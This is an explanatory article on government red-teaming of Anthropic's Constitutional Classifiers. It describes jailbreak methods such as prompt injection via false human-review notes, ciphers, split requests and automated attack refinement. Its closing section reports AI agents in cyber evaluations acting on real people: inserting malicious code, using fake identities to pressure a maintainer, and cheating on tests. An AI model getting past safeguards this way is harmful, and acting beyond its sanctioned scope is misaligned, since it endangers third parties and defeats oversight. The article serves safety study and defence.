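# Anthropic's 2025 post on US and UK government testing of its safeguards

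## What the post reports and which safeguards were tested

Anthropic's blog post *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (12 September 2025) describes a year of security testing of the company's AI model, Claude, by two government bodies. Anthropic's main claim is that the testers found ways around the filters that guard Claude against misuse, and that its engineers used the findings to strengthen them. Most of the post lists the weaknesses and the repairs. Anthropic then draws lessons on how companies and governments can collaborate on such testing, and ends by urging other AI developers to cooperate with the same bodies and publish what they learn.

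The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. It evaluates AI systems for national security risks under voluntary agreements with their developers. It is now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which is also the title of its official NIST page. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research organisation whose staff include specialists in attacking machine-learning systems. AISI welcomed Anthropic's post and a similar one from OpenAI in a companion statement, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

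The two bodies did red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They were looking for jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get it to produce what its safeguards should block. A jailbreak that works on one question may fail on the next. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a universal jailbreak as one that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field and draws out detailed, specific answers.

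The filters under attack were Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, models that sort text as harmful or harmless. CAISI and AISI each tested several versions of them on models including Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, before Anthropic released those models to the public.

### ASL-3 and the threat behind it

The post does not explain why Anthropic built these classifiers, and it never mentions AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Two reports that the company issued in May 2025 link the classifiers to ASL-3. One of them, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), calls the classifiers "central" to Anthropic's ASL-3 protections against misuse and adds in a footnote that at first they dealt only with biological weapons.

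The levels belong to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework in which the company commits to applying stricter protections if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability. Every Claude model before Opus 4 ran under ASL-2, which defended against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons largely by training the model to refuse them. ASL-3 is for models that could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, making or using such weapons. Its security measures protect the model's weights from theft, and its deployment measures, which include the classifiers, protect the running model from misuse.

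Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold requiring ASL-3 protections. It announced the protections as a precaution that it might later reverse, and it has not withdrawn them in any general way. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes a commitment to keep at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach the chemical and biological thresholds, and Anthropic applied them to Claude Opus 5.

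The threat model explains the focus on universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) focuses on a non-expert who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. This person cannot check the answers, so they must be reliable, and they must cover nearly every step of a long process in enough detail to act on. A jailbreak that yields one good answer in five is not much use to this person, whereas a universal jailbreak gives reliable, detailed answers throughout the process. ASL-3 therefore does not aim to stop every jailbreak or to block a single commonly available fact.

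Sharma and colleagues put numbers on this with a deliberately simple model. Suppose a process has $N$ steps and fails if any one of them fails. Suppose too that a novice succeeds at a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. With an unguarded model, the chance of getting through 50 steps is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. Now put the classifiers in the way, and let the attacker get full detail on 60% of the steps and half the detail on the rest, a guess that the researchers based on their most successful red-teamer. The average chance per step drops to

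$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77,$$

and $0.77^{50}$ is about two in a million. Sharma and colleagues, who ran the model as a simulation and took the median, estimate the reduction at around 100,000-fold.

They call the model illustrative, and it does simplify. Real steps depend on each other, and a novice whose attempt fails can ask again. Nearly all of the gap between the results with and without classifiers also comes from the length of the process. Over five steps, the same figures give 77% without classifiers and 27% with them, less than a threefold difference. So the case for concentrating on universal jailbreaks depends heavily on the assumption that the attacker needs help for a long time. Anthropic concedes that it is unsure about this, because someone might get a good plan out of the AI model in a short session and then carry it out alone. The company provisionally left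 that case out of its main analysis. It believes that the classifiers help there too, but says it is harder to be assured of that.

### How the classifiers work

The design that Anthropic published in early 2025 starts from a "constitution", a written list of rules describing forbidden and allowed content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a plain-language account of the method, gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. Describing the allowed content matters as much as describing the forbidden content, because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry tends to also block harmless requests such as homework questions. For the version on Claude Opus 4, the company used three categories, with a middle one for uses that could be legitimate but are relevant to the threat.

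Anthropic then turns the rules into training data using a helpful-only model, which is a language model trained to help but not to refuse. The model writes questions across all the categories of the constitution, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. In the next stage, data augmentation, the researchers create more examples by translating the existing ones, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several of these methods. They also give the helpful-only model descriptions of known attacks and ask it to invent new ones. Finally, they add ordinary, harmless text to reduce false alarms.

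Two classifiers come out of this, both of them language models with further training. The input classifier looks at the whole of what the user has sent, and can block it before Claude answers. Sharma and colleagues also trained it to catch attempts to set up a code between user and model, since the output classifier sees only the answer, and an answer in code may look innocent to anything that has not seen the question. (Anthropic's later exchange classifier judges the two together.)

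Checking outputs is harder because users see Claude's answers as the model writes them. Holding back each answer until it was complete would make users wait, and checking it after they had seen it would be too late. The classifier therefore gives a score at every token, the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step. The score estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, given the part written so far. If a score passes a set threshold, the system stops the answer.

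To train it, the researchers take an answer of $T$ tokens, written $t_{1:T}$, with a label $y$ that is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. Training then minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(y,t_{1:T})=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T})+\sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

The sum on the right runs over the answer's tokens and penalises the classifier for each score that is far from the true label. The penalty is binary cross-entropy, $-\ln p$ for a harmful answer and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a harmless one, so it is much larger for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one. The term on the left is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, weighted by $\lambda$. It keeps the model from drifting too far from normal language while it learns the new task.

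As an example with invented scores, a four-token answer might score 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6 against a threshold of 0.7. The system stops the answer at the third token, even though the fourth score would have been lower. If the answer is harmful, the penalties are 2.30, 1.20, 0.22 and 0.51, or 4.24 in all. Most of that comes from the low scores at the start, so training pushes the classifier to recognize harmful answers early. If the answer is harmless, the penalties are 0.11, 0.36, 1.61 and 0.92, or 2.99 in all.

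The fourth token's lower score reduces that last sum, even though in real use the spike at the third token would already have cut off the harmless answer. Sharma and colleagues therefore shift gradually, over the first three-quarters of training, from using the raw score at each token to using the highest score so far. With the highest score so far, the invented scores become 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.8, and the penalty for the harmless answer rises from 2.99 to 3.68. The shift is gradual because using the highest score from the beginning can make training unstable.

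A classifier that scores an answer as it is being written might block a harmful one too late, after the user has already read harmful text. To check for this, the researchers cut off blocked answers at the token where the score first crossed the threshold and examined what a user would have seen by then. In a test on about 10,000 jailbreak attempts, 117 of these fragments were still harmful, a little over 1%.

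### The evidence before the post

Anthropic got its first large body of evidence from a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* called for applicants in August 2024 and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The company invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. They spent over 3,000 hours trying to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden CBRN questions. An automated grader compared each answer with a helpful-only model's answer and counted it as a success if it had at least half as much detail.

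No participant got answers to all ten questions. Of 113 reports, nine passed the half-detail mark on more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues required detail comparable to the unguarded model's, no report passed on more than five, and the best total from any one person's combined submissions was six. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team traced it to a bug in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had triggered. Many of the better scores were also partly due to how the grader worked, because participants reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless or drew out very long answers that earned points for their length.

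The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which is too much for a commercial product. Refusing that much also makes it easier to block attacks, so the 3,000 hours of testing are weaker evidence about a usable system than they first appear.

Sharma and colleagues therefore built a second system, with smaller classifiers and a much longer list of permitted content, to guard a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. They tested it on machine-generated jailbreak attempts, including some that used techniques held out of the training data. The guarded model refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Refusals of questions about ordinary chemistry rose more noticeably. The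 system required 23.7% more computation.

These good figures come from a different system than the one that had withstood the human attackers, and an automated test can only recombine known tricks. Testing with people is harder to withstand because they can see what gets blocked and adjust. Anthropic ran such a test from 3 to 10 February 2025, when it let anyone try to get a Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by safeguards to answer eight chemical-weapons questions.

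The system held for five days. By the end, 339 people had passed the first question and four had passed all eight. Those four each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, with an average of 50. Anthropic judged that only one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. Another was a borderline case, and the other two had no method that met the contest's rules for universality. Successful participants used codes and ciphers, role-play, harmless words in place of telltale ones, and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text to mislead the system. AISI and the security firms Haize Labs and Gray Swan had already red-teamed other prototypes.

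How bad this result was depends on which features of the contest were realistic. Participants had a grader that told them whether an answer was good enough, and they relied on it heavily, with the sixth question taking at least 40 rounds of feedback. A real attacker would have to test answers in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could have patched them or investigated users who repeatedly triggered them. On the other hand, the attackers were volunteers with only a week and, at first, no prize money, and a determined group could put more time and resources into an attack.

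Anthropic also argues that the jailbreaks damaged the answers, and says that unguarded models scored "consistently much higher" on the grader's checklist. Its figures support this for seven of the eight questions, but on the second question the jailbroken answers averaged 4.8 points and the unguarded model's averaged 4.4. Participants moved on once they had a passing score, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the gap in scores between jailbroken and unguarded answers partly reflects when they chose to stop.

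Anthropic says explicitly that none of this was evidence about the classifiers deployed with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Those classifiers were smaller and had to raise fewer false alarms, and the company warned that they might be less robust than the earlier results implied. Anthropic had also run some tests on the release candidate. It blocked 98.3% of a collection of attacks that had worked in earlier bounty testing, compared with 93.1% for the system that had survived the first study. But nobody had designed those attacks to beat the new classifiers.

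Anthropic again asked outsiders to find new jailbreaks. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced a second bounty, which offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of the updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After it closed on 18 May, the participants moved on to Claude Opus 4. By the time Opus 4 launched, the bounty and other red-teaming had found what the company called "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks", and it said it had remedies for all of them.

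Anthropic had other measures in case attackers got past the classifiers. It ran slower, more thorough monitoring after the fact, paid specialist firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and had a procedure for retraining the classifiers on variations of any new attack. In one trial, retraining on the earlier half of a set of attacks cut the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, though deploying it could take days. With these measures in place, Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on no more than about one day in every five to ten.

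## The weaknesses the testers found and what Anthropic changed

Anthropic describes five kinds of weakness that the government testers found, and offers them as examples, not as a full list.

The first weakness was prompt injection. The classifiers are language models, so the text they judge can also influence them. The testers found that adding certain notes to that text, such as a false claim that a person had already reviewed it, could get harmful content past the classifiers entirely. The design relied on the classifiers judging everything in a conversation, but they accepted the attacker's claim as true. Anthropic says it has patched these weaknesses.

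The testers also developed a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges in ways standard detection methods missed. This undermined the assumption that harmful content would be recognizable when it reached the classifiers. Anthropic says the discovery prompted it to "fundamentally restructure our safeguard architecture" to address the whole class of weakness rather than only this exploit.

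The third weakness involved harmful requests disguised with ciphers, character substitutions and similar methods. A disguise works if Claude can read it and the classifier can't, so the defence depends on the classifier, often a smaller model, recognising the disguises that Claude can read. Anthropic says its improved detection blocks disguised content "regardless of encoding method".

In the fourth, the testers tailored universal jailbreaks to Anthropic's defences and disguised both the requests and the answers. One method split harmful text into harmless-looking pieces within a wider context, which defeats a filter that only detects harm contained in a single passage. Anthropic says it made "targeted improvements" to its filters.

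Finally, the testers built automated systems that improve an attack step by step. They had recently used one to turn a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal jailbreak. Anthropic defends its safeguards partly by arguing that a universal jailbreak takes many hours of skilled human work, which automation can reduce. Anthropic was still using this result to improve its safeguards when it published the post.

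Anthropic describes only the first weakness as patched. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic described two tiers of response. It could often adjust the classifiers within 1 to 10 days, but attacks that revealed a fundamental weakness might need new techniques or a new architecture, which would take weeks to months. The prompt injection repair seems to belong to the first tier and the restructuring to the second. The post gives no dates for either, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic met those timelines.

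Some later evidence suggests that repairs were slower than planned. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says that jailbreaks found through its bounty and outside red-teaming "took longer to remediate than we had hoped", though it had fixed all but the most recent. It also knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since May 2025, so its forecast that such jailbreaks would rarely be available had held up, although that forecast relied partly on repairs being quick.

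### The redesign

In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic published a redesigned system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. This is probably the restructuring that the post mentions, although neither the post nor the paper confirms it. The attacks that the new system addresses closely resemble the second and fourth findings, and the researchers thank both AISI and CAISI for red-teaming versions of it.

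The old system's input and output classifiers worked separately. An attacker could get past the input classifier by scattering a request through harmless material and having Claude reassemble it. An attacker could also get past the output classifier by having Claude answer in harmless-sounding words whose real meaning depended on the question, because that classifier checked only the answer.

The redesign replaces the separate input and output classifiers with one exchange classifier. It first checks the user's prompt, then checks Claude's answer in batches of tokens as Claude writes it, with the prompt still in view. This also helps against requests split into scattered pieces, because the pieces often come back together in the answer in a form resembling ciphers the classifier has already been trained to block. The researchers reused the input classifier, which needed no special training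 for the new job. But it was larger than the old output classifier, so having it read every answer increased the computation the safeguards used by 50%.

To reduce computation, the researchers split the check into two stages. The first uses little computation and screens all traffic, passing suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. It never refuses anything itself, so a false alarm at this stage uses some extra computation but doesn't block a user, and the researchers could make it very sensitive. In the first version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. Together with newer models and engineering improvements, this design used 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier.

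The production version has an even cheaper first stage, a linear probe. This is a simple weighted sum of Claude's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. Claude produces them anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing to run. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, and the system then combines the two scores:

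$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

A positive score means harm is more likely than not. For example, if the probe scores 2 and the second-stage classifier scores −3, the result is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the classifier's score outweighs the probe's. The researchers found that the combination works better than either one alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

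They also changed how training treats the harmless opening of a harmful answer. In the earlier example, with token scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6, the first two tokens accounted for 83% of the penalty when the answer was harmful, even though nothing harmful may have appeared by then. The probe's training multiplies each token's penalty by a weight:

$$w_t=\frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

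Here $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score averaged over the latest 16 tokens, and the researchers set $\tau$ to 1. Without the averaging, the weights in the example are 0.02, 0.07, 0.66 and 0.25, and the first two tokens' share of the penalty falls to 32%. If the answer is harmless, the false alarm at the third token accounts for 81% of the penalty, up from 54%. Training therefore pushes the probe less to flag harm too early and more to avoid false alarms.

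The researchers ran the production system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic for a month starting 1 December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. Anthropic says in a plain-language summary that the system adds roughly 1% more computation, a small fraction of what the earlier system added.

### How much stronger the new system is

The main evidence of robustness came from bounty participants, not government testers. They tried to get answers to eight forbidden CBRN questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. The table shows their counts and the rates per thousand queries. The last column adds 95% Poisson intervals calculated from those counts.

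| System | Serious weaknesses | Queries | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 |

The production system's rate is 73% lower than the old system's, but one discovery is very little evidence. The Poisson interval covers the true rates that are reasonably consistent with the observed count. Testing at this scale would have a 2.5% chance of finding at least one weakness if the average were 0.025, and a 2.5% chance of finding at most one if the average were 5.57. Dividing both averages by 198 gives the production system's interval, which overlaps with the old system's.

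Two systems can differ even when their intervals overlap, so a direct comparison is useful. Participants found 14 serious weaknesses across the two systems. If both were equally robust, the production system would account for at most one of the 14 about 15% of the time, because it received fewer queries. The result favours the new production system but isn't conclusive. The calculation may also overstate the evidence, since it treats queries as independent, and one person may send thousands while working on a single attack.

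The researchers also changed the conditions for the last two systems. They replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with grading criteria and shifted the rewards towards universal jailbreaks. The practice material should have made attacks easier, which counts in favour of the new system. The smaller rewards for partial successes might have discouraged participants from submitting them, which would make the new system look better than it is.

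The time attacks took is also somewhat encouraging. Against the old system, participants found four jailbreaks that got it to answer all eight questions at half detail, after an average of 27 hours. They found one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none against the production system in about 1,736 hours of testing, though its one serious weakness took only 30 hours to find.

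Still, bounty results can understate what the best attackers can do. The researchers say in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system through substantial effort and automated tools. They don't name these experts or report a similar test of the production system.

A jailbreak that gets past the classifiers may still make Claude's answers worse. The researchers tested this with GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the output. Guessing would get about 25%. The novice in Anthropic's threat model would have no way to spot the errors and could follow a jailbroken model's advice for weeks without making progress.

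The gap between the two attacks is less reassuring. As the researchers acknowledge, it suggests that attackers could find methods that do less damage. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, supports this worry. AISI says its universal jailbreaks extract forbidden information almost as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would provide it.

### What later attacks showed

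Anthropic's claim to block disguised content "regardless of encoding method" is too strong if it means every possible encoding. Cunningham and colleagues argue only that the exchange classifier makes disguises harder for attackers to find. AISI points out that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it can converse in an encoding that a weaker monitoring model can't decode. The probe might help because it works from Claude's own activations, but it is unlikely to catch everything.

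UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported in February 2026 that an automated attack had produced a universal jailbreak of Constitutional Classifiers. AISI thinks better classifiers alone may not be enough against such attacks, and advises companies to monitor for suspicious patterns across many requests. AISI had also broken OpenAI's safeguards, and it told both companies before publishing. AISI says both companies developed specific countermeasures, which it is still testing with them.

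AISI needed months of research to develop the attack, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. The attack is therefore well beyond the ability of the novices ASL-3 is mainly meant to stop. AISI also withheld some details of the method. The result is more worrying in the longer term, because a technique that takes experts months to invent can become much easier to use once someone automates it well.

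It isn't clear how far Anthropic has followed the advice about patterns. Its February 2026 Risk Report lists less emphasis on after-the-fact monitoring among the changes since May 2025. This seems to go against that advice, although such monitoring need not compare requests with each other. But Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target of January 2027 for automated investigations of misuse across many users and interactions, which will focus on cyberattacks at first.

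AISI's record suggests that safeguards can delay experts but don't keep them out. By December 2025 it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, but in some cases this took much more effort than before. For one unnamed model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for biological misuse. For another, released six months later, AISI had to develop a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours of expert work. AISI credits this kind of progress to added layers of protection, including Anthropic's classifiers. It found much less progress in some other companies' systems and outside biological misuse.

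The evidence on Claude models from 2026 is mixed. After Amazon researchers got Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says CAISI researchers tested the safeguards before and after this change and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's account of CAISI's view, and it covers cybersecurity, not CBRN weapons. No one had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by 30 June, three weeks after its release.

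In October 2026, Anthropic compared its automated red-teaming system with the bounties it had run since April on its biological weapons classifiers. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the automated system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. Anthropic did not publish the scores, so readers can't tell whether any of these attacks was universal. But the results suggest that the number of weaknesses bounty participants find is becoming a poor guide to how many exist.

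### What the post leaves out

The September 2025 post gives readers very little information for judging the five findings. Anthropic does not say how many weaknesses the testers found, how often the attacks succeeded or how many hours they took. It says testers found weaknesses both before and after deployment, but not which ones reached the public versions of Claude. It also doesn't say whether CAISI or AISI made each finding, or whether either attacked the repaired classifiers again and confirmed that the fixes worked.

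Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed description of an attack could help others copy it. But figures for hours and success rates carry much less risk, and both Anthropic and AISI have published such figures elsewhere. In 2026 Anthropic proposed a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily someone could obtain it. Of these, the post covers only the number of tasks, by calling some of the jailbreaks universal.

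## The access the testers were given and why it mattered

Anthropic says more about the access it gave the testers than about the weaknesses they found. Its first lesson is that government red-teamers find more sophisticated vulnerabilities when they have deeper access to the system. The UK AI Security Institute's companion statement also says that its work with both Anthropic and OpenAI benefited from in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards. NIST (2025) credits the testing with concrete security improvements, but relies on the two companies' posts for this.

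### The four kinds of access

Anthropic gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards before launch. Without such access, outside testers can attack only what a company has already released, and real attackers may find the weaknesses first. With a prototype, testers can find a weakness, wait for a fix and test again before release. This process takes staff time and may delay the release. The findings may also not apply to the released system if it differs from the prototype.

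The testers also had versions of the model ranging from unprotected to fully guarded. When an attack fails, an outsider often can't tell whether Claude refused, a classifier blocked it or Claude couldn't understand the disguised request. A tester with several versions can first find an attack that works on an unprotected model, then add the defences back and see which one stops it.

Some of these versions were helpful-only models, which let testers measure how much an attack damages Claude's answers. An outsider who extracts a long, confident answer may not know what is missing from it, while a tester can compare it with the helpful-only model's answer. But a helpful-only model will answer dangerous questions for anyone who gets hold of it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that a malicious evaluator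 could use one to help with a cyberattack.

Anthropic's internal documents described the architecture of the safeguards, their known weaknesses and the content rules, down to specific prohibited requests and the criteria for judging answers. An outsider has to guess at all of this and may spend days getting an answer the classifiers were never meant to block. But if the documents leaked, they would save an attacker the same work. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work with several companies could inadvertently pass one company's knowledge to another. Testers who start from a company's list of known weaknesses may also look less hard for others.

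Finally, the testers could see the classifiers' scores as they worked. Suppose a classifier blocks anything that scores above 0.7, and it blocks three wordings of a forbidden request. An outsider learns only that all three were blocked, but a tester who sees scores of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.74 knows that the third wording came close to getting through and can start from there.

The advantage of seeing scores grows quickly with the number of things to vary. If an attack depends on ten either-or choices and only one combination works, someone who sees only "blocked" or "allowed" will need about 512 attempts on average. A tester who also sees a score that drops with each right choice can change one thing at a time and will need at most 11. Real scores are much messier, but they still give some indication of which changes help.

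Scores also help the defender see how much margin a system has. A system that blocks every attack at 0.71 has much less margin than one that blocks them all at 0.99. But an attacker who obtained the scores could use them as the testers did.

This access was broad but not especially deep by the standards of AI auditing research. Researchers usually distinguish black-box access, where an evaluator sees only a model's outputs, from grey-box access to some of its internal workings and white-box access to all of them. Charnock and colleagues count queries to a helpful-only model as black-box access, even with the classifiers switched off. Anthropic's post doesn't mention access to Claude's weights or activations, or permission to train the model further. The classifier scores come closer to grey-box access, but they give information about the safeguard rather than Claude. The testers' main advantage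 over outsiders was therefore information about the defences.

Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage the risks of wider access. They suggest using accounts that expire automatically, keeping records of what each evaluator did, and giving evaluators only the access their role requires. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes another option, "de facto white-box" access, which lets evaluators run any process on a model without being able to copy it. Anthropic doesn't say which protections it required of CAISI and AISI.

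### Repeated testing and different kinds of tester

Anthropic's second lesson is that testers find more complex problems through sustained work than in a single evaluation. The collaboration began with consultations and grew into continuing access at various stages of development. During critical phases, the company had daily communication channels and frequent technical discussions with the testers.

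This is plausible, because building the tailored jailbreaks among the findings required knowing Anthropic's defences well. Testers who return after a repair can also check whether it stops variations on the original attack. But testers in daily contact with a company may come to share its assumptions. Anthropic says that CAISI and AISI instead challenged its thinking about evidence, monitoring and rapid response, but it gives no examples.

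Outside evaluators also typically get days rather than weeks, according to Charnock and colleagues, who report that AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic released that model later in the same month as the post. The limit may not have applied to work on the classifiers, since AISI has described testing the model for misalignment, which is a different kind of test. But it shows that a continuing partnership doesn't guarantee much time with each new model.

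The third lesson is that government experts and bug bounties complement each other. A bounty brings many reports from people with varied skills, while a specialist team is better able to find subtle weaknesses that take deep technical knowledge. Governments also have expertise in intelligence analysis and threat modelling. AISI wrote in October 2024 that state evaluators have a unique ability to bring national security information into their tests. This matters particularly for weapons questions, because a bounty participant can show that Claude answered a forbidden question but may not know whether the answer would help anyone build a weapon.

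### Whether deep access makes a fair test

Testers who have internal documents and live scores may find attacks that no real attacker could build. A company could then spend months defending against those attacks, and readers could think the public system is weaker than it is.

One reply is that a defence shouldn't depend on secrecy. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have designed systems on the assumption that the enemy knows how they work. Documents leak, and attackers can learn a lot by trial and error. AISI's automated attack of February 2026 needed no feedback except whether the classifier had blocked each attempt, so hiding the scores would not have prevented it. Another reply is that a weakness is easiest to fix before launch, even if attackers would have taken a long time to find it.

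These replies justify giving the access, but some findings are still more urgent than others. An attack that works only with live scores is less useful to the novices ASL-3 is meant to stop than one that needs only an ordinary account. Testers could find an attack with full access and then try to rebuild it without the scores or documents. Anthropic doesn't say whether CAISI or AISI did this, or which kinds of access the testers needed for each of the five findings.

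The post also doesn't compare testing with and without deep access, and independent research only partly makes up for this. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that some problems, such as rare failures, are hard to find from outputs alone, and that auditors need both white-box access and information from outside the model. Charnock and colleagues reach a similar view, citing experiments by Che and colleagues in which red-teaming was more effective with access to a model's internal state than with queries alone. These experiments are evidence for deeper access, but Anthropic doesn't say it gave testers access to its models' internal state.

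*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more cautious, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaving open when auditors need more. It also points out that black-box results reflect how a system behaves in practice. Results from a prototype or an unprotected model lack this advantage, so testers need to repeat important attacks on the system the public will use.

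Anthropic is very likely right that access helped the testers, but nobody has measured how much. A direct test would give two equally skilled teams the same number of hours and show the scores and documents to only one of them. None of these papers reports such an experiment. Comparing the government testers with bounty participants can't replace it, because the two groups also differ in skill and available time.

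### The July 2026 incident

The risks of testing with protections removed became much clearer in July 2026, when AI agents that AISI was testing acted against real people and organisations. An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps without a person directing each one. AISI was running a capability test to measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The test did not assess safeguards and was unrelated to the classifiers that guard against weapons questions.

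The agents' task was to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, because if a filter blocked an attack, the testers couldn't tell whether the model could have completed it. AISI also allowed the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance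 had prevented it.

Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) went wrong in this way, compared with one of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. These rates are a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Some prompts also contained mistakes that led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. AISI says these mistakes don't fully explain the behaviour, since agents sometimes acted the same way when they had everything they needed.

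AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of their test environment. It had not told them to avoid using that access against real people, and had assumed that models with alignment training wouldn't need the instruction. Mythos 5 was therefore not a helpful-only model with all its protections removed. A model trained never to refuse might be even riskier in the same conditions.

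*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up investigation for AISI, recreated the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

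AISI had some warning. In April it had reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) worked out the organisation's name and a human operator's identity. On 21 July, four days before the unsanctioned activity began, it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Its general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, and staff stopped the runs within an hour, but AISI had not been monitoring the agents' actions in real time.

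Other testers have had this problem too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, also during cyber evaluations without the usual safeguards. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations. These incidents are a reason to contain such models more tightly wherever they run, but only a weak argument for withholding them from governments in particular.

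The danger also depends on what a test allows a model to do. Testers of the weapons classifiers can send prompts and read the answers without giving the model any way to act on the internet. The main risks then are that harmful text leaks or someone misuses the unprotected model. A cyber evaluation needs an agent that can run programs and use a network, so the agent itself can do damage.

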